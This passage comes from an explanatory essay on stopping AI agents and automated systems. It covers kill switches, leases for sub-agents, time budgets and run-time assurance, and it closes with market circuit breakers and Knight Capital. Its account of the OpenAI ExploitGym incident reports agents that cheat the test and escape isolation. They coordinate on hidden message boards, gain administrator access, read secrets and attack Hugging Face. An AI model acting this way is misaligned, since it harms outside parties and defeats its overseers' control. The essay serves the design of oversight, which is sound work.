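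Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the operator revokes an agent's access by not replacing its credentials, which expire within minutes. An agent acting every two seconds could still take 150 actions in five minutes. The system therefore also checks a kill switch each time the agent asks to act, so that a stop takes effect at the next action. This check has to be fast because every request waits for it. Oswal and Cadeddu say the design is running in private pilots but give no measured results.

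An agent can also delegate parts of its task to *sub-agents*, which have their own sessions and may run on other machines. Stopping the parent doesn't necessarily stop them. Stopping the sub-agents first may not work either, because the parent may treat each one as a crashed worker and start a replacement. A safer order is:

1. Prevent the agent and its sub-agents from starting new sub-agents or scheduling new jobs.
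2. Stop the parent.
3. Stop every sub-agent on a list that the system has kept from the start.
4. Check for processes and connections that are still active, since a tool may report a stop while the process keeps running.

The software that launches sub-agents should keep the list of those running, because the parent agent's record may be incomplete. Another approach is to give each sub-agent a *lease*, a permission that expires after, say, 30 seconds unless the system renews it. To stop the whole task, the operator stops the renewals. This also stops sub-agents that nobody knew about, as long as they cannot act without a lease.

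Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook. If an agent has told the operating system to run a clean-up script at midnight, the script will run even if the agent stopped at noon, unless somebody finds the entry and deletes it. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo payments or commands it has already sent. Somebody has to refund the payment, or send a new command to a battery that is discharging. The stop can itself cause damage if the agent was halfway through moving a company's records to another database.

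After a halt, some processes may continue on machines that the operator doesn't control. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a company can act alone only where it governs every agent in the system. If a sub-agent is running on another company's server, the operator can revoke the credentials it issued but has to ask the other company to stop the process.

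### The time budget

An intervention is useful only if it comes in time:

detection time + decision time + actuation time < time until the harm

Detection time runs from the start of the dangerous behaviour to the alarm, decision time from the alarm to the order to stop, and actuation time from the order until the agent has stopped. Stopping the agent quickly can't make up for a slow decision. If a monitor raises an alarm within ten seconds and the operator can stop the agent in one second, but a person takes 30 minutes to review the alarm, the review accounts for nearly all of the delay.

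During that review, an agent that acts every two seconds can take up to 900 actions:

30 minutes × 60 seconds ÷ 2 seconds = 900 actions

A gate would check all 900 actions before they ran, although it could misjudge some. It would also delay every action, including the harmless ones. If each check takes half a second, the agent completes 720 actions in half an hour instead of 900. If a person spends a minute approving each action, 900 actions take more than 15 hours.

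A compromise is to suspend the agent as soon as the alarm sounds and review the case while it waits. Each false alarm then loses up to half an hour of the agent's work. In the earlier example, about 58 alarms a day remained after a second check. Suspending an agent for each could take up to 29 hours of agent time a day, which is tolerable if the system runs hundreds of agents. For most software agents, suspending first seems the better default, since losing half an hour of work usually does less harm than 900 unsupervised actions.

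Suspension still comes too late for a single command that wipes a database. Only a gate can prevent that.

### A late stop at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but they got past both restrictions. Many looked for ways to cheat the test instead of solving their tasks.

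OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

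The agents' activity then overloaded the shared service, which went down late on July 4. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had internet access and a message board again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood the wider implications of the first message board. The leaders handling the July incident didn't know what the other team had seen in May. In effect, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and reset the breaker without finding out why the agents had behaved as they did.

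METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that the task didn't call for attacking Hugging Face's real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A latch that another agent can reset could fail in the same way.

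At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once, but they think an unexpected external process probably killed them. The attack continued, and agents that were still running downloaded Hugging Face's source code early on July 13.

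Hugging Face shut the attackers out later that day. It revoked the stolen credentials and had the cloud company Modal lock the agents out of a customer's computing environment they were using as a base. The agents lost access but kept running. In its reasoning, one agent attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when its security tool flagged unusual use of credentials on the internal network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool, and created a new administrator account. At one action every two seconds, a single agent could have taken about 10,000 actions between the alert and the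 start of the shutdown.

After the runs were stopped, responders spent the first hours of July 20 shutting down six groups of software containers that the agents had created, removing 22 administrator accounts and disabling 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face, blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut all outbound network access from the affected research environment.

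By July 23, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models behind most of the attack had been shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the models' weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found another saved version from the same family still in use and stopped that too, which completed the shutdown ten days after the alert.

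Files that agents leave behind can also be dangerous, even if all of those agents are stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The June 27 alert supports this reading, because it came two weeks before the attack and people investigated it. Better detection alone would not have helped that day. A strict limit on running time might have helped, because it works without an alarm or a decision, and some of the July agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

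### OpenAI's response system

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but they were not running on these evaluations. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders can end the run.

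OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that a severe alert is a false alarm. On June 27, the run continued because nobody judged a stop necessary. The new rule improves on this by making a pause the default, but an agent acting every two seconds can still take 1,800 actions if the notification and the review each take the full 30 minutes.

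OpenAI was also building tools to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and to halt every run of a given type across the company. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In early July it lacked clear rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it, and it has promised clearer ones.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time for a team that took 30 minutes to decide what to do. But the estimate comes from a test on a known incident. For its review of the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, and the estimate may be too favourable if the current monitors include those improvements.

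The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI has since deployed a central stopping system called Control Room. Each research task has its own identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the task still has permission, and Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the task. This works much like the lease described earlier. A monitoring model can also order the stop, which removes the wait for a person.

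Output stops within 35 seconds of the decision to halt. The delay occurs because the software stores each permission and reuses it for a short time instead of checking again before every output. An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 actions in that time. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Stopping a model's output should halt any sub-agents running under the same identifier, because they cannot choose a next step without the model. It would not by itself stop a script an agent had already started or remove an account it had created. It also could not stop a sub-agent running on a model outside OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI continuously checks its own systems for models running outside Control Room.

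### The cost of failing closed

A breaker's monitor that is down 0.1 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. During those hours, the agents are idle if the breaker fails closed and work unguarded if it fails open. Adding monitors that must each approve every action increases the idle time when the breaker fails closed. With three such monitors and independent faults, the agents are idle for about 26 hours a year.

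These figures assume that breakdowns happen at random. An adversary who can crash the monitor of a fail-open system can choose when the system runs unguarded, and that adversary may be the AI itself. In a fail-closed system, crashing the monitor only stops the work, which is usually less harmful, though not when people depend on the batteries for power.

Control Room fails closed. If a fault or an attack disables it, every model request that depends on it is blocked until it recovers, so one outage can halt a great deal of research at once. When The Insider reported on the system, this behavior already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days.

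Oswal and Cadeddu accept the same drawback in their own design, which refuses actions when the checking service is down. But they let the component that records unfamiliar actions fail without stopping anything, because the system has already refused those actions. A designer can limit outages by making a component fail closed only if its failure would let an action through unchecked.

A standby monitor also reduces outages, unless the same fault disables both monitors. Storing permissions for longer can keep agents running through a brief outage, but it also slows a deliberate stop. Preventing these interruptions is worth the effort because people who lose hours of work to a broken monitor will be tempted to switch it off.

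Even a working safeguard can block people who are investigating an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack with leading commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and it advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. A company that investigates incidents with AI agents will have a similar problem if its own circuit breaker has stopped them all.

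## What takes over when a system cannot simply stop

A halted coding agent usually leaves little behind except unfinished work. An aircraft that loses its controller in a steep turn keeps turning and loses height. A car that loses its controller on a motorway coasts without steering, or stops in a lane where the drivers behind don't expect it. On a power grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. If an operator cuts off a large plant, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls far enough, protective relays disconnect customers and sometimes other plants.

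Systems that cannot simply stop still have safe states, but something has to steer them there, so their circuit breakers need a fallback controller. A car can park at the roadside. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it fly a circle clear of obstacles. The circle is safe only until the fuel runs out.

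### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* is a form of run-time assurance with four parts: an unverified controller that performs well, a verified fallback, a monitor, and a switch that gives control to the fallback when the monitor detects danger. Engineers proposed it in the 1990s for testing new controllers and installing upgrades on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

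Simplex is attractive for AI controllers because nobody has to verify the neural network. The safety argument covers only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so it still holds after developers retrain the network. Tests before deployment cannot cover every situation an AI will meet, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex for the rest.

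The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard for drones, F3269-21. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) gives each part a name:

| Part | Job | Example in a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex Function | Flies the aircraft without proof that it is safe | Neural network that chooses the path |
| Input Manager | Checks incoming data and passes on what the other parts can trust | Compares satellite position with motion sensors |
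| Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who is in control | Predicts whether the drone can still turn before a boundary |
| RTA Switch | Passes on the output of the selected source | Connects either the network or the fallback to the autopilot |
| Recovery Function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Turns back and lands |

Only the Complex Function may go unverified. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were in the working group that revised the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the parts around it must meet the level of assurance its job would otherwise have required. If an error by the Complex Function could destroy the aircraft, engineers must build the monitor and the fallback to the strictest level. They still have a lot of verification to do, but on much simpler software.

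The standard also distinguishes two limits. The aircraft must never cross the *predefined bounds*, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The *trigger threshold* lies inside those bounds, so the fallback has time to act before the aircraft reaches them.

Designers must then check *coverage*, which means that every condition in which the Complex Function will operate has a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid flight in that condition. For example, a drone whose only fallback is to land where it is has no coverage over a lake.

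### When to hand over

A vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond saving. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore needs to know the *safe set*, meaning the states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. The switching rule follows:

The AI should stay in control only if the fallback could still keep the system safe starting from any state the AI could reach before the next chance to intervene.

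"Could reach" includes the worst command the AI is able to give, because the monitor makes no assumption about what the AI will do.

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Up to 0.4 seconds can pass between one check and the brakes responding to the next check. The AI could accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The fallback then brakes at 6 m/s².

- Distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.4 + ½ × 2 × 0.4² = 8.16 m
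- Speed after the delay: 20 + 2 × 0.4 = 20.8 m/s
- Braking distance from that speed: 20.8² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 36.05 m
- Total: about 44.2 m

The switch must therefore occur at least 44.2 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor leaves the AI in control at a closer check, the car might not stop in time. A designer who counted only the braking distance from 20 m/s would set the threshold at 33.3 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at more than 11 m/s.

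The same rule applies to the battery dispatcher after the storm has cut the cable. If the fallback supplies only essential equipment, which draws 1 megawatt, and a crew needs six hours to repair the cable, the fallback needs 6 megawatt-hours. If the houses draw 4 megawatts and the monitor checks every three minutes, the dispatcher could use another 0.2 megawatt-hours between checks, so the monitor has to hand over while at least 6.2 megawatt-hours remain. If the repair takes eight hours, that reserve will run out before the cable is fixed.

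### A pilot unconscious over Arizona

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, applies this rule to human pilots. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at that moment. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain on its digital map, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

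In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's automatic system took over and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

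The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. A 1995 study of how late the system could act had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since the pilot would already have pulled up.

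The system is fail-open, meaning that it must not start a recovery if a supporting component has failed, and the pilot then flies unprotected. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This design makes sense with a competent pilot on board, but it's harder to defend when the main controller is an unverified AI.

The Arizona rescue is good evidence that a simple fallback can save an aircraft whose main controller has failed completely. However, the terrain was mapped and did not move, and the pilot was not working against the system. He could interrupt a recovery or turn the protection off, and an AI flying the aircraft should not be able to do either.

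### Proving the pattern

NASA has a mathematical proof of the Simplex pattern. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, describe how they checked it with PVS, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The proof treats the AI as a black box. To use it, a designer has to show three things about a particular system:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the AI in control holds or the fallback can take over.
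2. From any safe state, whatever the AI does before the next check leaves the system safe. If the monitor then trips, the fallback can take over.
3. Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues worked through three drone examples. In one, an AI flies a fixed-wing drone inside a circular zone, and a warning ring surrounds the zone. When the drone enters the ring, the fallback turns it around and flies it back towards the centre. The ring has to be wide enough for the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. For a drone with a top speed of 25 m/s, a check every two seconds and a turning radius of 100 metres, that comes to 250 metres:

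25 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 250 m

The proof applies to equations that describe a drone. The paper explicitly leaves aside the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. For example, real wind could widen the turn, making the ring too narrow.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch is abrupt, so a car may go from full acceleration to full braking in one step. Near the threshold, control may also flip back and forth between the AI and the backup controller, though hysteresis can reduce this. Another approach is a filter that changes each of the AI's commands only as much as safety requires.

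Many such filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large and only slowly when it is small. At zero it may not shrink at all. If the AI's command breaks the inequality, the filter finds the closest command that satisfies it.

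For the car, a natural margin is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v² ÷ (2 × 6)

With the simple choice α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the inequality limits the acceleration to 6 × (h ÷ v − 1). Leaving delay aside, the limits at 20 m/s are:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² (gentle braking) |
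| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter does not restrict the AI at 60 metres, and the braking then builds up gradually. A steeper α would let the AI drive normally for longer but make the filter brake harder at the end.

A learning controller may counteract the filter that limits its commands. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), a learned component constantly adjusts a drone's flight to compensate for modelling errors, and a filter corrects commands that would push the drone past its attitude limits. The learned component could treat the filter's corrections as another error and work against them. The design therefore removes the effect of these corrections from the error signal that the learned component responds to.

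Engineers can write down a usable h for a car and a wall, but rarely for a complicated machine. Many filters avoid this problem by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the state a command would lead to, and they allow the command only if the manoeuvre still works from there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters judge the AI's plan only through the backup manoeuvre. If the backup can only brake, the filter will stop a car that the AI was about to steer safely around an obstacle. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) reduces this problem by simulating several backups in parallel and choosing among those that work. The method has run on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual obstacles.

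### Returning control, and fallbacks nobody has verified

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently after a trip. The *neural Simplex architecture* returns control to the neural network once the system is safely inside its limits, and retrains the network to make it less likely to repeat the unsafe command. Its developers tried it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safe controller also passes limited information to the neural one, which reduces unnecessary trips.

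Returning control automatically is more acceptable here than it was for the coding agent that deleted files, because the switching rule ensures that the fallback can recover the vehicle every time. An engineer still needs to look at a controller that trips ten times in an hour.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance. The fallback can be another neural network, because the monitor checks its plans during operation:

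1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in something safe to continue forever, such as flying in separate circles.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command in the plan it stored earlier.

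The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the system always has a safe plan to follow, however badly both controllers perform.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the monitor set to require 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. The monitor appears to have predicted the flights with the same aircraft model that produced them, so the result is weak evidence about real aircraft, which never match their models exactly. The architecture can allow for such differences, but the monitor then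 has to check a range of possible futures instead of one.

### What the guarantees depend on

All of these guarantees assume that the designer knows the safe set, that the sensors are right and that the fallback works.

The safe set changes with the conditions. On a wet road where braking is limited to 3 m/s², the car in the earlier example needs about 80 metres. A monitor that still used 44.2 metres would let the car hit the obstacle at nearly 15 m/s. The set may also omit something important. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safeguards for self-driving cars mostly check for local dangers such as collisions. A car could make every turn safely and still run out of charge before reaching its destination.

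The problem is much harder for software agents. Physics limits where a car can be in 0.4 seconds, but no comparable law limits what a company's systems could look like after an agent runs one command. Engineers can restrict an agent to actions they know how to reverse, but that is a much weaker basis for a guarantee than a braking distance.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can fail together with the AI when both use the same corrupted camera stream. False readings can mislead the controls of a power grid in the same way.

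*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested two remedies for position data that is merely poor. Learned controllers had to keep small drones apart while satellite navigation was unreliable, and both remedies used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. A barrier-function filter on the controllers' commands made no measurable difference to safety. Giving the controllers the worst-case positions as input cut near collisions by 90 per cent. The researchers think the filter, which looked only one step ahead, disrupted the controllers' learned way of resolving conflicts over several steps.

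The result suggests that adding a filter does not always make a system safer. But the better remedy relies on the learned controller to respond well to the danger, so it would give little protection against a controller that had learned the wrong behaviour.

The fallback also needs enough force left to act when it takes over. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets its switching threshold below the angle at which the backup controller would need its full force. A fallback that takes over later may give the right command but lack the force to carry it out.

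### A robotaxi that moved and a fleet that stopped

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its designers intended it to clear the lane after a minor collision, so it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

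Investigators hired by Cruise found that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. It therefore chose to move out of traffic, which is often sensible after a side impact. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but with a person under the car, the only safe option was to stay still. A safer rule would have kept the car still until it had good evidence that nobody was underneath.

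California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Staying still can cause trouble too. On December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can proceed. The outage caused so many requests at once that cars were left waiting for answers.

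If 20 employees each answer two requests a minute, the team can handle 40. When 100 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 are left unanswered, and the last car in the queue waits another 15 minutes. On an ordinary day the same team might answer nearly every request immediately. The outage was a common-cause failure, because one event made many cars need the same fallback at the same time.

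Each car that stopped probably avoided causing a collision, but together the cars obstructed the city during an emergency. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce requests for human checks, but it also means fewer checks when junctions are unusually confusing.

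## What trading halts show about thresholds for many interacting systems

A stock market crash, like Waymo's traffic jam, can happen when participants all react at once. Many stock market participants are now fast computer programs. Since 1988, US exchanges have had rules that automatically halt trading for all participants.

### Three thresholds and a moving band

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies fell 22.6 per cent. Exchanges introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers the next year. The current version dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 companies. A computer receives the index every second and compares it with the previous day's closing value.

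| Fall in the index | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13 per cent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20 per cent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two thresholds can each cause only one halt a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading. After a halt, each stock reopens with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

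The exchanges took several attempts to settle on these numbers, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The original limits were set in index points, and the lower one, 250 points, was a 12 per cent fall in 1988. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that this was a fall of only 4.54 per cent. The breaker tripped for the first time that month. When trading resumed half an hour later, the index fell another 200 points and hit the second limit, which closed the market for the day.

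The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, which turned out to be too high. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, some stocks traded for as little as a penny, but the breaker never tripped because the Dow fell only about 9 per cent before recovering within minutes. A limit in fixed units can go out of date for AI agents too. A cap of 10,000 transactions a minute might be generous for this year's agents and far too strict once there are ten times as many.

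The Flash Crash also led to price bands for single stocks. According to the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), each band follows the stock's average price over the preceding five minutes. The band acts first as a gate, so if the average is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the band acts as a breaker and trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

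Because the band moves with the price, it catches sudden jumps but not slow declines. A stock that fell 1 per cent every five minutes would lose more than 11 per cent in an hour without touching its band. The market-wide breaker measures from the previous day's close, which stays fixed all day, so it does catch slow declines, but only those that affect the whole index.

### Four halts in March 2020

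The current market-wide circuit breaker first tripped in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. It tripped four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 per cent threshold.

| Date | Time of trip | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

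The exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time. CME, which runs the market for futures on the S&P 500, took about a minute longer, because its staff halted trading by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings were sharp at first, then eased to about the size seen on other turbulent days that spring. However, the group's members run the circuit breaker, large trading firms advised them, and the swings might have eased without a halt.

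*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to separate the effect of the halts from other influences with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It finds that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. It concludes that the halts helped overall.

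### China's four-day breaker

China's CSI 300 index lost 45 per cent over three months in the summer of 2015. On January 1, 2016, regulators introduced a market-wide breaker that would halt trading for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues describe what followed in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On January 4, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the 7 per cent limit at 1:33. On January 7 it hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58. The market had opened at 9:30, so investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day.

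The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

The limits were both too low and too close together. *Weekly Review 1/2016*, from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, noted that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and the one that ends the day is 13 points.

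### The magnet effect

Prices may move faster towards a threshold as they get close to it, a possibility economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose a pension fund has to sell 60,000 shares before the market closes. It would normally sell 10,000 an hour to avoid pushing the price down. If the index has fallen 6.5 per cent and a fall of 7 per cent will end trading for the day, the fund may sell all 60,000 shares at once. If enough other funds do the same, their selling trips the breaker.

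Jian and colleagues looked for this in Chinese index futures. They found 13 sudden price jumps in 2,700 minutes (0.48 per cent of minutes) in the ten trading days before the breaker began, and 10 in 624 minutes (1.60 per cent) while it was in force. The average jump was also more than twice as large with the breaker in force. Jumps became more likely as the index neared the threshold, though ordinary volatility did not rise. The pattern did not appear in a comparison period when the index also moved sharply but there was no breaker. This evidence is suggestive, but it includes only ten jumps, over four days, with the breaker in force.

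In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market mathematically with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility rises drastically near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. MIT Sloan reports that they also found support for this "magnet effect" in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Even so, a breaker in the model can leave investors better or worse off overall.

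Other researchers found the opposite. WFE, the exchanges' industry association, studied trades and quotes around the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back just before them. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined all ordinary domestic shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 and found that prices moved more slowly as they approached their daily limits, especially on the way down. But a study of 345 Taiwanese stocks in 1998 and 1999, summarised in *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence of the same at the lower one.

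The Working Group also rejects a magnet effect at 7 and 13 per cent. Its evidence is that the index fell 6.07 per cent on March 11, 2020, without reaching 7, and that it never reached 13 after any of the four halts. This evidence is weak, because the group did not test whether selling sped up as the index neared a threshold. On March 16 the index crossed 7 per cent one second after the market opened, so stock traders had hardly any time to react.

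These results may conflict partly because the rules differ. When a stock reaches a daily price limit, traders can still trade at that price if someone will take the other side. A 15-minute halt does little harm to most investors, while China's second threshold stopped trading until the next day. The incentive to rush should be strongest when a halt is long and the threshold is close. This would explain why the breaker failed in China and worked tolerably well in the United States, but two bad days in one country and four in the other are too few to confirm it.

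### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

A market-wide breaker does little to stop an error at a single firm. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital received 212 small orders from customers. Its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, turned them into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Because the unwanted buying and selling nearly balanced, the problem might not have shown up in an index.

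The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a technician who did not copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that program on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the program when an order was complete, so the program kept sending orders.

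Knight had several safeguards:

- An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- The account that collected the unwanted stocks had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.
- The main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
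- Other checks could reject bad orders, but they came before the router, and the router was creating the bad orders.

One more check, after the router, might have prevented most of the loss:

shares sent to the market ≤ shares customers ordered

Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. A gate has to come after the last component that can create or change an action, because it can't check actions that are created or changed after it.

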